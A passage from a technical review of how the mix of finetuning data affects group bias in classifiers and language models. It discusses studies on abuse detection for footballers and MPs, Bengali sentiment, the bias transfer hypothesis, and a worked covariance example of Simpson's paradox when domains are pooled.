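Kirk and colleagues finetuned DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft language model from 2021, on all 15 combinations of the four cells: four single cells, six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together. They used three random seeds for each combination. They also tried the smaller DistilBERT, which consistently scored lower.

They ran each combination under two budgets. The full budget uses all 3,000 training tweets from every cell, so a pair has 6,000 and the full set 12,000. The fixed budget always totals 3,000 tweets, with 1,500 from each cell in a pair and 750 from each in the full set. If a mixture does better under the full budget, the cause could be variety or volume. The fixed budget keeps volume constant, so any difference there must come from the composition of the data or from chance.

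More recent work shows how much it matters to control for the amount of training data. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hate speech detectors on machine-written text about 34 groups. On 12 poorly detected groups, a detector trained on all 34 had an average F1 of 79.9%, against 55.6% for detectors trained only on the group in question. But the detector trained on all the groups had about 67,000 examples, while the others had about 2,000 each. In a separate test with another model, the researchers increased the number of groups from one to 34 while keeping the total at 2,000 examples. Average F1 rose by 0.4 points according to their text and 1.8 according to their table, so most of the 24-point advantage in the first test probably came from the additional data.

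### Scores for each combination

The table gives DeBERTa's macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, counting each label equally however rare it is. Each figure is the highest of three runs. The first five columns of scores use the full budget, and the last uses the fixed budget.

| Training tweets sent to | Male footballers | Female footballers | Male MPs | Female MPs | All test tweets | All test tweets, fixed budget |
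|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male footballers | 0.656 | 0.719 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Female footballers | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| Male MPs | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.710 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Female MPs | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Male and female footballers | 0.639 | 0.709 | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Male and female MPs | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.692 | 0.687 | 0.683 | 0.664 |
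| Male footballers, male MPs | 0.659 | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 0.713 |
| Female footballers, female MPs | 0.612 | 0.687 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Male footballers, female MPs | 0.658 | 0.690 | 0.694 | 0.681 | 0.724 | 0.715 |
| Female footballers, male MPs | 0.608 | 0.699 | 0.710 | 0.669 | 0.721 | 0.703 |
| All except female MPs | 0.623 | 0.736 | 0.701 | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.710 |
| All except male MPs | 0.648 | 0.726 | 0.694 | 0.682 | 0.734 | 0.698 |
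| All except female footballers | 0.664 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.692 | 0.736 | 0.713 |
| All except male footballers | 0.591 | 0.694 | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.695 |
| All four | 0.634 | 0.713 | 0.709 | 0.684 | 0.728 | 0.707 |

On the combined test set, covering both domains helped more than adding training tweets. Every pair that covered both domains scored at least 0.703 with 3,000 training tweets, while the single-domain pairs reached only 0.668 and 0.683 with 6,000. But half the combined test set comes from a domain that the single-domain models were not trained on. Within their own domain, those models did about as well as the two-domain pairs. For example, the football pair scored 0.639 on male footballers, and the two-domain pairs scored between 0.608 and 0.659.

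### Transfer between domains and between genders

Changing the domain hurt performance much more than changing the gender. Averaged over runs, models trained on footballers of both genders had a macro-F1 of 0.654 on footballers and 0.576 on MPs. Models trained on men in both domains scored 0.718 on men and 0.724 on women, while models trained on women scored 0.722 on women and 0.690 on men.

These pairs of scores come from different test sets, which may not be equally hard, so it is safer to compare models on the same test set. On tweets to women, training on tweets to men (0.724) worked as well as training on tweets to women (0.722). On tweets to men, training on tweets to women was 0.028 worse than training on tweets to men. This may be due to the number of abusive tweets in the training data rather than gender itself, because the two male training sets contain 1,874 abusive tweets and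 the two female sets contain 1,351. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They did find that models transferred better between cells that shared more vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.7, and cells in the same domain shared the most. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose a related explanation. They kept the amount of finetuning data constant and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%, using images and toxic online comments. The share affected accuracy a good deal for some subgroups and hardly at all for others. It tended to matter more when the pretrained model already represented the two subgroups differently. On this account, domain matters more than the target's gender because the model represents football and politics tweets more differently than it represents tweets to men and tweets to women. The paper's proof covers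 only models in which just the final layer is trained, so it does not directly apply to ordinary finetuning.

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports that models trained on general harmful language often did poorly at detecting misogyny. The same base models did considerably better after finetuning on examples of misogyny.

### The gap between male and female targets

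Kirk and colleagues studied how well models generalize and do not report the gap between men and women for one-domain and two-domain models, but it can be roughly calculated from their scores. The table below compares models trained on 3,000 tweets each. Within each row, the number of domains changes but the gender of the people in the training data does not. The gap is the score on tweets to women minus the score on tweets to men.

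| Gender in training | Tested on | One domain: men, women | Gap | Two domains: men, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Footballers | 0.656, 0.719 | +0.063 | 0.634, 0.722 | +0.088 |
| Men | MPs | 0.710, 0.665 | −0.045 | 0.686, 0.657 | −0.029 |
| Women | Footballers | 0.586, 0.676 | +0.090 | 0.604, 0.679 | +0.075 |
| Women | MPs | 0.681, 0.683 | +0.002 | 0.660, 0.667 | +0.007 |

Adding the second domain widened the gap in two rows and narrowed it in the other two. The gap's average size was 0.050 with or without the second domain, and it never changed sign. By this measure, mixing domains neither reduced the bias nor shifted it to the other gender.

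The composition of the data within a domain seems to matter more. Under the full budget, models trained on male but not female footballers scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher on female footballers than on male ones. For models trained on female but not male footballers, that gap was 0.08 to 0.10. Each range covers one model trained only on football and three trained on both domains. The pattern was the same for MPs. Scores were 0.035 to 0.045 higher for men when the only MPs in the training data were male, and nearly equal when they were all female.

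When the finetuning data already included both genders, adding the other domain widened the gap slightly, from 0.070 to 0.079 for footballers and from 0.005 to 0.025 for MPs. However, these mixtures also had twice as much data.

All these differences are small enough to be noise. Each score is the highest of three runs, so the figures for men and women may come from different runs, and the gap between them may not exist in any single model. Rare labels add more noise, because only 132 of the 3,000 tweets to female footballers are abusive or critical, yet these two classes determine half of the macro-F1 for that group.

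The scores also cover all four labels. The same comparison isn't possible for abuse alone, because Kirk and colleagues published a breakdown of errors by label only for models trained on one cell or on all four cells, not for the two-cell models in the table.

### Unequal detection

These gaps measure something different from the template tests in the sentiment experiments, where only the group name changed. Kirk and colleagues compared performance on different real tweets, with the names of tagged users replaced by general tokens. A model can do worse on tweets to women if the abuse they receive is harder to recognise, even if it doesn't react more negatively to women. The result is still unfair if moderators rely on the model, because women would get less protection.

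Unequal detection can also distort research on who receives abuse. Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, combined two models, one finetuned on the DoDo tweets to male MPs and the other on those to female MPs. On test tweets, the combination found 65% of the abuse aimed at men (its recall) and 56% of the abuse aimed at women. Of the tweets it flagged, 71% and 67% really were abusive (its precision). The researchers then applied it to 28 million tweets and it flagged 11.4% of those sent to men and 9.4% of those sent to women, which suggests that abuse is 21% more common in tweets to men. The errors on the test set allow a rough correction:

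$$\text{actual rate} \approx \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The corrected abuse rates are 12.5% for men and 11.2% for women, a relative difference of only 11%. The human labels support this correction. In random samples of 5,500 tweets per gender, annotators found abuse in 13.5% of tweets to male MPs and 12.0% of tweets to female MPs, a relative difference of 13%. Unequal detection therefore seems to have made the gender difference look nearly twice as large as it was.

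This example also shows that a score over four labels can hide a gender gap in detecting abuse. The single model trained on both male and female MPs had a macro-F1 gap of only 0.005 between the genders. The combined models, trained on the same tweets to recognise only abuse, missed noticeably more of the abuse aimed at women than of the abuse aimed at men.

Detection is uneven in Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as well as in small research models. Zhang and colleagues found that it had an F1 of 89.6% on hate speech about religion and 78.3% on hate speech about sexuality. Training on all 34 groups did not remove such differences in their small detector, whose scores still ranged from 67.1% for Asian people to 87.9% for immigrants among the 12 groups they examined.

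### Better average accuracy and group gaps

Mixing domains can improve predictions without adding data. In *Investigating Cross-Domain Behaviors of BERT in Review Understanding*, Lu and Jiang (2023) finetuned BERT to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of car parts, garden products and musical instruments. They trained on one, two or all three domains, always with 2,500 reviews. The table shows the typical error in stars (root mean squared error), so lower is better.

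| Training reviews | Car parts | Garden | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested domain only | 0.640 | 0.721 | 0.728 |
| All three domains | 0.678 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

The three-domain model was slightly better than the specialists on garden products and instruments, and worse on car parts. Averaged over these three tests, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.696 for the specialists and 0.702 for the three-domain model. But across all seven test sets, four of which mixed domains, the three-domain model had the lowest average error of any model, at 0.670. Lu and Jiang report one selected model per training set, without repeated seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

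Lu and Jiang did not measure anything by demographic group, so their results can't show whether the mixture made performance more equal across groups. Average accuracy can improve when errors fall for the largest group, even if they rise for a smaller one. Suppose men wrote 80% of the reviews, and a model is correct on 80% of men's reviews and 70% of women's. If those accuracies change to 86% and 66%, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, but the gap between men and women doubles from 10 points to 20.

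In all four comparisons in the gap table, adding the second domain raised the score on the combined test set, by between 0.025 and 0.080, but the gap between men and women narrowed in only two. Adding tweets sent to male MPs to a training set of tweets sent to male footballers raised the combined score from 0.688 to 0.713 but widened the gap on football tweets from 0.063 to 0.088.

The same thing happens with hospital data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained simple prediction models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". To control for the amount of data, they also tried adding 1,000 more patients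 from the original hospital. This usually helped, but at some hospitals it too made predictions worse for a minority group.

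## How far the finetuning data decides a model's bias

Adding a domain can change a model's bias only if that bias depends on the finetuning data. If pretraining fixed how a model treats each group, finetuning it on reviews, tweets or both would leave its bias the same. Researchers can test this by finetuning the same pretrained model on many datasets and checking whether it favours the same groups each time.

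### Nineteen Bengali datasets and two pretrained models

Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, tested this on Bengali sentiment classifiers. They finetuned two pretrained models, the multilingual mBERT and the Bengali-specific BanglaBERT, separately on each of 19 public datasets, which produced 38 classifiers. The datasets averaged about 16,400 labelled texts and came from sources including social media, news sites, online shops and novels.

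The test sentences, mostly in pairs, varied in gender (female or male), religion (Hindu or Muslim) or nationality (Bangladeshi or Indian). Some named the group explicitly, while others indicated it through a personal name or a regional word. For example, Bengali speakers usually call water *pani* in Bangladesh and *jol* in India. One of the mBERT classifiers gave "Water is an important element of the environment" a positive score of 0.98 with *pani* and 0.11 with *jol*.

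The table shows how many of the 19 datasets led each model to give one group significantly higher average scores.

| Favoured group | mBERT | BanglaBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women / neither | 12 / 5 / 2 | 11 / 4 / 4 |
| Muslims / Hindus / neither | 11 / 7 / 1 | 12 / 2 / 5 |
| Bangladeshis / Indians / neither | 12 / 4 / 3 | 7 / 6 / 6 |

The same pretrained model can favour men or women, Muslims or Hindus, depending on the finetuning dataset. But many of these preferences are slight. Average scores differed significantly between groups in 76% to 84% of the classifiers, depending on the attribute, though the group significantly affected whether the label was positive or negative in only 24% to 32%.

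The favoured group also changed with the pretrained model. In 37 cases, mBERT and BanglaBERT both had a clear preference after finetuning on the same dataset, and in 12 of these the preferences were opposite. They agreed in the other 25, but about 22 agreements would be expected by chance because most classifiers favoured men, Muslims and Bangladeshis. Two of the 19 datasets made mBERT favour women and BanglaBERT favour men. Some of the reversals could also come from the random seed, because Das and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

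The domain did not determine the direction of the bias either. Three of the datasets came from Bengali news sites, and mBERT favoured men after finetuning on one, women after another and neither after the third. Das and colleagues also tested for a link between bias and the gender, religion and nationality of the people who built the datasets, and found none. That test was weak because they had this information for only 12 datasets, and all the developers of those datasets were Bangladeshi.

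They conclude that BanglaBERT generally produced less biased classifiers than mBERT, mainly because its classifiers favoured the same group less consistently. They compared how often the classifiers labelled each group's sentences positive in ten splits of the test data. For 17 of the 19 finetuning datasets, mBERT favoured the same gender in all ten splits, compared with 13 for BanglaBERT. The counts were 15 and 14 for religion, and 14 and 11 for nationality.

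A preference can be less consistent without being smaller. The paper also measures how far scores differ within pairs of sentences. By this measure, BanglaBERT averages slightly higher than mBERT for gender (63 against 60) and religion (44 against 37), and lower only for nationality (41 against 50). The choice of dataset made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. For gender, the measure ranged from 7 to 147 across the mBERT classifiers and from 4 to 111 across the BanglaBERT ones. Even the low values are hard to interpret, because Das and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers identified sentiment correctly, and a poor classifier can look unbiased.

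### Authors, partisans and novels

Three other studies changed the finetuning text more deliberately. Garimella, Mihalcea and Amarnath (2022), in *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*, compared finetuning BERT on text written by historically disadvantaged groups with finetuning it on text written by advantaged groups. Finetuning on text by certain groups reduced BERT's gender and racial biases without any special debiasing method.

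Finetuning data can also make bias much worse. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, finetuned 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. They had the models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a separate classifier to label the sentiment. Before finetuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher for "they" than for "we". After finetuning, these figures rose to 361% and 550%. The study measured bias against outsiders in general, not against a protected group, but it shows how much ordinary finetuning can change a model.

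Hu and colleagues also edited the tweets before finetuning the smallest GPT-2 model. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences, or half of the negative "they" sentences, made little difference to the biases. Removing all sentences of both kinds reduced the biases to about their original level or below. Adding a second domain that only halves the share of hostile text may therefore leave most of the bias from finetuning in place.

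In the third study, *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019 and finetuned a separate copy of each of three large models on each decade's novels. They then gave the models unfinished sentences, such as one about a CEO, and recorded who appeared in the completions. Llama 3 70B made the CEO a woman in 8% of completions after training on novels from the 1950s and in 22% after training on those from the 2010s. The share of completions that linked Islam with defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48%, and the share in which a mathematician was Black fell from 28% to 6%.

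Each percentage comes from 50 completions, so the number of female CEOs rose only from 4 to 11. The trends are also uneven. For Islam and the monument, the figures for the seven decades were 22%, 34%, 18%, 36%, 26%, 38% and 48%. With this much fluctuation, only the larger changes are good evidence that the decade of the novels mattered.

Madhusudan and colleagues go further and attribute the biases mainly to the books, not to the pretrained models. They point out that the three models ended up alike. Averaged over decades, for example, the nurse was a woman in 69% to 73% of completions for all three. But the pretraining data for all three probably included female nurses too, so this similarity doesn't show where the association came from. The differences between decades are better evidence, because the pretrained model stays the same and only the books change.

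### The bias transfer hypothesis

Many researchers had expected pretraining to matter more than the finetuning data. According to the *bias transfer hypothesis*, stereotypes that a model learns in pretraining carry over into its behaviour after finetuning. In a weaker version, the pretrained model mostly determines the harm that the finetuned model does. If either is right, the most effective way to reduce bias is to fix the pretrained model, and the choice of finetuning domains matters little.

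*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, using two tasks. In the first, the model predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies. The model counts as biased if it recognises an occupation more often for people whose biographies had used "he" than for those described as "she", or the reverse. In the second task, the model judged whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic. Here it counts as biased if it wrongly flags harmless comments more often when they mention a particular group, such as gay people.

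The researchers changed the pretrained model while keeping the finetuning data the same. They tried three kinds of change:

- adding random noise to the model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words
- applying SentDebias, an algorithm that removes the part of the embeddings most associated with gender
- skipping pretraining altogether and starting from random weights.

None of these interventions changed the final biases much. SentDebias reduced the pretrained model's gender bias, but after finetuning, the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from "he" biographies as from "she" biographies. Even when the researchers randomised weights, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with that of the ordinary model.

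The toxicity results were less clear. The correlation was 0.64. Noise and skipping pretraining each slightly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay". The classifier without pretraining was also much less accurate (67% compared with 94%), so its biases are harder to compare.

Steed and colleagues then used a regression to separate the two possible sources of bias. For occupations it has the form

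$$\log \mathrm{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\,\pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

TPB is the final bias for occupation *y*, measured as the rate of correct predictions for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies. PRB is the pretrained model's bias, which depends on how strongly it associates "she" or "he" with the occupation in a template sentence *s*. π is the share of "she" biographies for that occupation in the finetuning data. The last two terms adjust for differences between templates and between versions *m* of the pretrained model.

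In the biography task, bias tracked the finetuning data more closely than it tracked the pretrained model's bias, contrary to the hypothesis. Raising the share of "she" biographies by 10% went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct predictions. Lowering the pretrained model's bias by 0.3, roughly what SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5%, and in the wrong direction. In the toxicity task, the pretrained model had some influence. A large rise in its negative associations with a group (one standard deviation) went with 3.7% more false alarms, while a 10% rise in the share of toxic mentions in the finetuning data went with 6.3% more.

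These figures don't prove that the finetuning data caused the bias. Occupations with few women in the finetuning data also have few women in the pretraining text, so π partly reflects both. The experiments that altered the pretrained model are stronger evidence because they kept the finetuning data the same.

### Which part of the finetuning data counts

Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, but the model's biases barely changed, and correlated at 0.94 with those from the original data. Their explanation is that the share of "she" biographies is a proxy for something else in the text that causes the bias, such as the different ways people write about male and female surgeons.

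Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT. They too found that the finetuning data had more influence than the pretrained model and that equalising the numbers didn't help. They then used BERT's embeddings to find the common words closest to "he" and "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. After finetuning on the edited text, the pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation. The bias therefore came largely from words that reveal gender indirectly and remain after the pronouns are removed.

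Deleting words worked less well for toxicity classification. In both studies, removing mentions of groups such as gay people from the finetuning comments reduced bias only in models without pretraining. Baksi and colleagues' classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and they suspect that BERT had learned its use as an insult during pretraining. Removing a group from the finetuning data does not erase what the model learned about it in pretraining, and adding a domain that rarely mentions the group probably wouldn't either.

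### Evidence that pretraining decides

A more recent experiment reached the opposite conclusion. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset originally paired with each. Instruction datasets consist of requests with good responses. The researchers finetuned each model on both datasets, with three random seeds per combination, to see whether models' biases were more alike when they shared pretraining or when they shared finetuning data.

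Pretraining predicted a model's pattern of bias better than the finetuning data did. The researchers sorted the models into two groups, first by pretrained model and then by instruction dataset, and calculated how well each sorting separated the patterns of bias. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), sorting by pretrained model scored 0.104, sorting by dataset scored 0.028, and random sorting scored 0.014. When they used results for individual test scenarios instead of one average per bias, the scores were 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for dataset. Pretraining was also the better predictor in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned on two datasets.

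All these scores are low, so even models with the same pretraining had quite varied biases. The two main models differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may have preserved more of the pretrained model's behaviour. But the Llama 2 and Mistral versions did not use LoRA, and they also grouped by pretrained model.

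### How far the two results conflict

The two conclusions contradict each other as general claims about where bias comes from, but the experiments are easier to reconcile because they involved different biases and very different finetuning data. Every biography in the occupation task contains information about how people in that job write and are described, and many of those details correlate with gender. An instruction dataset probably contains little that would teach a model to resist or follow an anchor. When the finetuning data contains little that is relevant to a behaviour, the model is likely to keep behaving as it did before.

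The tasks also differ, because a classifier learns a new decision, such as choosing between surgeon and nurse, entirely from the finetuning labels, while an instruction-tuned model still produces text as it did before, but in a more helpful form. Stereotyping and in-group bias were only 2 of the 32 cognitive bias tests, so their results could have followed the finetuning data without changing the overall pattern much.

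The Bengali study comes closest to answering this question for group bias, because it varied both the pretrained model and the finetuning dataset. Changing the dataset often changed which group was favoured, and so did changing the model. Finetuning on several domains instead of one could therefore change a model's bias, but a result for one pretrained model may not hold for another.

### Carrying reduced bias into a new dataset

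An earlier round of finetuning might protect a model against bias that later finetuning data can introduce. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They first finetuned RoBERTa on one or more datasets with a method that reduces bias. They then replaced the final classification layer and finetuned the model on a new dataset without that method.

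They mostly used explanation regularization in the first stage. It measures how much a prediction changes when a particular word, such as "Muslim", is removed from the text, and penalises the model for large changes. For some datasets they instead used adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to predict a sensitive attribute from the model's internal representation, and the model is trained to make that prediction harder.

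For hate speech, the researchers tested the final model on 77,000 template sentences that mention various groups. They added up how far each group's false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the model flags, was from the overall rate:

$$\mathrm{FPRD} = \sum_{z} \left|\mathrm{FPR}_z - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{overall}}\right|$$

The researchers also measured accuracy on 25,000 harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention a group. A third test used tweets in African American English, which toxicity classifiers often wrongly flag as toxic. The researchers treated all these tweets as harmless, so accuracy is again the share of texts that the classifier doesn't flag.

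The table compares models with no earlier finetuning to models finetuned earlier on one, two or three datasets. The final datasets came from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the social network Gab, and Twitter. The rows with mitigation show the versions that used explanation regularization wherever possible.

| Final dataset and measure | Mitigation in first stage | None | One | Two | Three |
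|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront, FPRD (lower is better) | Yes | 11.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| | No | 11.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Stormfront, accuracy on news (%) | Yes | 73.1 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| | No | 73.1 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 64.2 |
| Gab, FPRD (lower is better) | Yes | 20.0 | 12.2 | 12.3 | – |
| | No | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.4 | – |
| Gab, accuracy on news (%) | Yes | 72.1 | 75.3 | 68.4 | – |
| | No | 72.1 | 66.7 | 72.4 | – |
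| Twitter, accuracy on African American English (%) | Yes | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.1 or 81.4 | 81.1 |
| | No | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.1 or 81.0 | 80.7 |

With one earlier dataset, the benefit of mitigation partly survived ordinary finetuning. FPRD on the template sentences fell from 11.5 to 6.9 for Stormfront and from 20.0 to 12.2 for Gab. Training on an earlier dataset without mitigation accounted for a good part of this drop.

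Finetuning on several earlier datasets did not preserve more of the benefit than finetuning on one. For Stormfront, FPRD rose with each added dataset, although accuracy on news sentences was best with two. For Gab, adding a second dataset left FPRD unchanged and made accuracy on news sentences worse than with no earlier finetuning. For Twitter, one pair of earlier datasets did slightly worse than a single dataset, and another pair did slightly better. With adversarial training, the single dataset had already reached 81.2%. Jin and colleagues caution that the gains are "not automatic for each new dataset added". Scores on the template sentences varied between runs by about one to three points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

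The results for gender were unstable. The final task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and bias was measured as how much better the model did when the answer fitted a stereotype. This gap was 8.0 points with no earlier finetuning, 9.3 with one earlier dataset and 8.7 with three. Another version with three earlier datasets had a gap of 4.9, but that figure comes from a single run because the other five runs failed to produce a usable model.

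The experiment did not isolate the effect of adding domains, because each added dataset also targeted a different bias. One set of tweets was meant to reduce dialect bias, and the biographies were meant to reduce gender bias. Training on several datasets together in the first stage also made the tasks share one network, which can help or hurt each task.

The rows without mitigation are more relevant to the question of domains because they involve only ordinary finetuning. Adding tweets to Gab posts in the first stage raised FPRD on Stormfront from 8.3 to 11.0, but adding the same tweets to Stormfront posts lowered FPRD on Gab from 14.0 to 12.4. The effect of adding a source seems to depend on the data it is added to and on the target dataset.

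The lasting benefit from one dataset is compatible with the failure of SentDebias in the experiments by Steed and colleagues, because SentDebias edits only the word embeddings, whereas Jin and colleagues retrained the whole network, often on a task similar to the final one. They found that after this training, the model relied less on group names and was also less likely to start relying on them when the final finetuning began. Freezing the network to protect this benefit usually backfired. In the move from Gab to Stormfront, for example, it raised FPRD from 6.9 to 8.2 and cut the F1 score from 56 to 47.

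### Changing the language errors and not the answers

Finetuning text can affect bias even when it contains no new information about any group. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) took standard bias tests and inserted mistakes common among English learners, such as wrong prepositions, missing articles, verb errors and misspellings. Gender bias generally increased with the number of errors.

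In WinoBias, one of the tests, the model must identify which of two workers a pronoun refers to. When errors affected about 30% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 89.0% to 84.9% on sentences that fit a gender stereotype and from 59.8% to 50.5% on sentences that contradict one. The gap grew from 29.2 to 34.4 points. The researchers attribute the wider gap to models relying on stereotypes when they have trouble following a sentence.

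To test this, they finetuned two copies of the model on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles that resemble WinoBias. They removed every puzzle with an explicit gender word or an occupation from WinoBias, so that the training could not directly correct the stereotypes. Both copies were trained to give the same answers, which were the model's own correct responses to the clean puzzles. The only difference was that one copy was trained on clean puzzles and the other on puzzles with errors.

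On BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions that invite stereotyped answers, errors in the questions increased bias in the original model and in the copy trained on clean text, but not in the copy trained on text with errors. On WinoBias, bias rose in all three, but least in the copy trained on text with errors, and the difference between that copy and the clean-text copy was statistically significant. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, errors in the questions were as harmful after training on text with errors as before. The researchers ran this experiment on only one model.

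Domains often differ in this way. Tweets, whatever their topic, contain more mistakes and odd grammar than newspaper articles. Adding tweets to a training set could therefore make a model rely less on stereotypes when it processes messy text, even if none of the tweets mentioned a demographic group.

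## How pooling domains creates or cancels a link between group and label

Pooling can also change a model's bias through proportions alone. A mention of a group may be unrelated to the label in each of two datasets, yet predict the label quite well when the datasets are combined. This can happen even if neither dataset contains unfair text or mistaken labels. Pooling can also hide a link that exists in both datasets.

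### Two terms in the covariance

Let *A* equal 1 if a text mentions a particular group and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Y* equal 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and let *D* be the domain the text comes from. The covariance of *A* and *Y* measures how they vary together:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y) = E[AY] - E[A]\,E[Y]$$

Here *E* is an average over all texts, so *E*[*A*] is the share that mention the group and *E*[*AY*] is the share that mention it and are positive. The covariance is zero if texts that mention the group are positive as often as other texts, and negative if they are positive less often.

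The same definition holds inside each domain, where it can be rearranged as

$$E[AY \mid D] = \operatorname{Cov}(A,Y \mid D) + E[A \mid D]\,E[Y \mid D]$$

Averaging this over the domains gives *E*[*AY*] for the whole pool. Substituting the result into the first formula gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y) = E[\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y \mid D)] + E\big[E[A \mid D]\,E[Y \mid D]\big] - E\big[E[A \mid D]\big]\,E\big[E[Y \mid D]\big]$$

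The last two parts are, by definition, the covariance of *E*[*A*|*D*] and *E*[*Y*|*D*], so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y) = E[\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y \mid D)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(E[A \mid D],\, E[Y \mid D]\big)$$

The first term is the average link within domains, weighted by domain size. The second is the link across domains, which is negative if the domains that mention the group most often also have the fewest positive texts, and positive if they have the most.

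With two domains, the second term is simple to calculate. If the first domain supplies a share *w* of the pool, the domains mention the group in shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ of their texts, and shares *y*₁ and *y*₂ of their texts are positive, then it equals

$$w(1-w)(a_1-a_2)(y_1-y_2)$$

Pooling creates a link only if the domains differ both in how often they mention the group and in their share of positive texts. Otherwise, the second term is zero.

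### A link that neither domain contains

Suppose 10% of product reviews mention the group and 70% of all reviews are positive, while 50% of political comments mention the group and 30% of all comments are positive. Within each domain, texts that mention the group are positive as often as texts that don't. A researcher pools 1,000 texts from each domain.

| | Texts mentioning the group | Of these, positive | Other texts | Of these, positive |
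|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 100 | 70 (70%) | 900 | 630 (70%) |
| Comments | 500 | 150 (30%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Pool | 600 | 220 (37%) | 1,400 | 780 (56%) |

In the pool, 37% of texts that mention the group are positive, compared with 56% of other texts, because most mentions of the group come from the domain with the lower share of positive texts. The first term of the covariance is zero and the second is 0.25 × (−0.4) × 0.4 = −0.04. Dividing their sum by the product of the shares of texts that do and don't mention the group, 0.3 × 0.7, gives the gap of −0.19.

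Balancing labels overall would not have prevented this, because the pool is already exactly half positive. Making the comments a small minority would not have prevented it either, since the gap is still 12 percentage points with nine reviews for every comment. Real sources can differ in their label rates by nearly as much as these two, as Aguirre and Dredze's Trustpilot reviews and tweets did.

However, the mechanism can't explain the wider spread that Levy and colleagues found after pooling five languages. The languages have equal label rates, so the second term is zero for every group.

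### Links that cancel or reverse

Opposite links can also cancel. Suppose half the texts in each domain mention the group. In reviews, 60% of the texts that mention it are positive, compared with 40% of the texts that don't. In comments, the percentages are reversed. The covariance between mentioning the group and having a positive label is +0.05 in reviews and −0.05 in comments. It is zero in an equal pool, because half of each kind of text is positive. A classifier that learned only the pooled proportions would treat the group neutrally, but one trained on either source alone would not.

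Partial cancellation is more likely than exact cancellation, because the first term is an average and can't be stronger than the strongest link in any one domain. The second term has no such limit, and can outweigh the first even when the link has the same direction in both domains. In the first example, suppose instead that texts mentioning the group are 10 points more positive than other texts in each domain.

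| | Positive, group mentioned | Positive, other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 80 of 100 (80%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Comments | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Pool | 280 of 600 (47%) | 780 of 1,400 (56%) |

The group is now 9 points behind in the pool, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The first term is +0.017 and the second is −0.036. A mixture like this could reverse the direction of bias while barely changing its size.

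### When a classifier would use the pooled link

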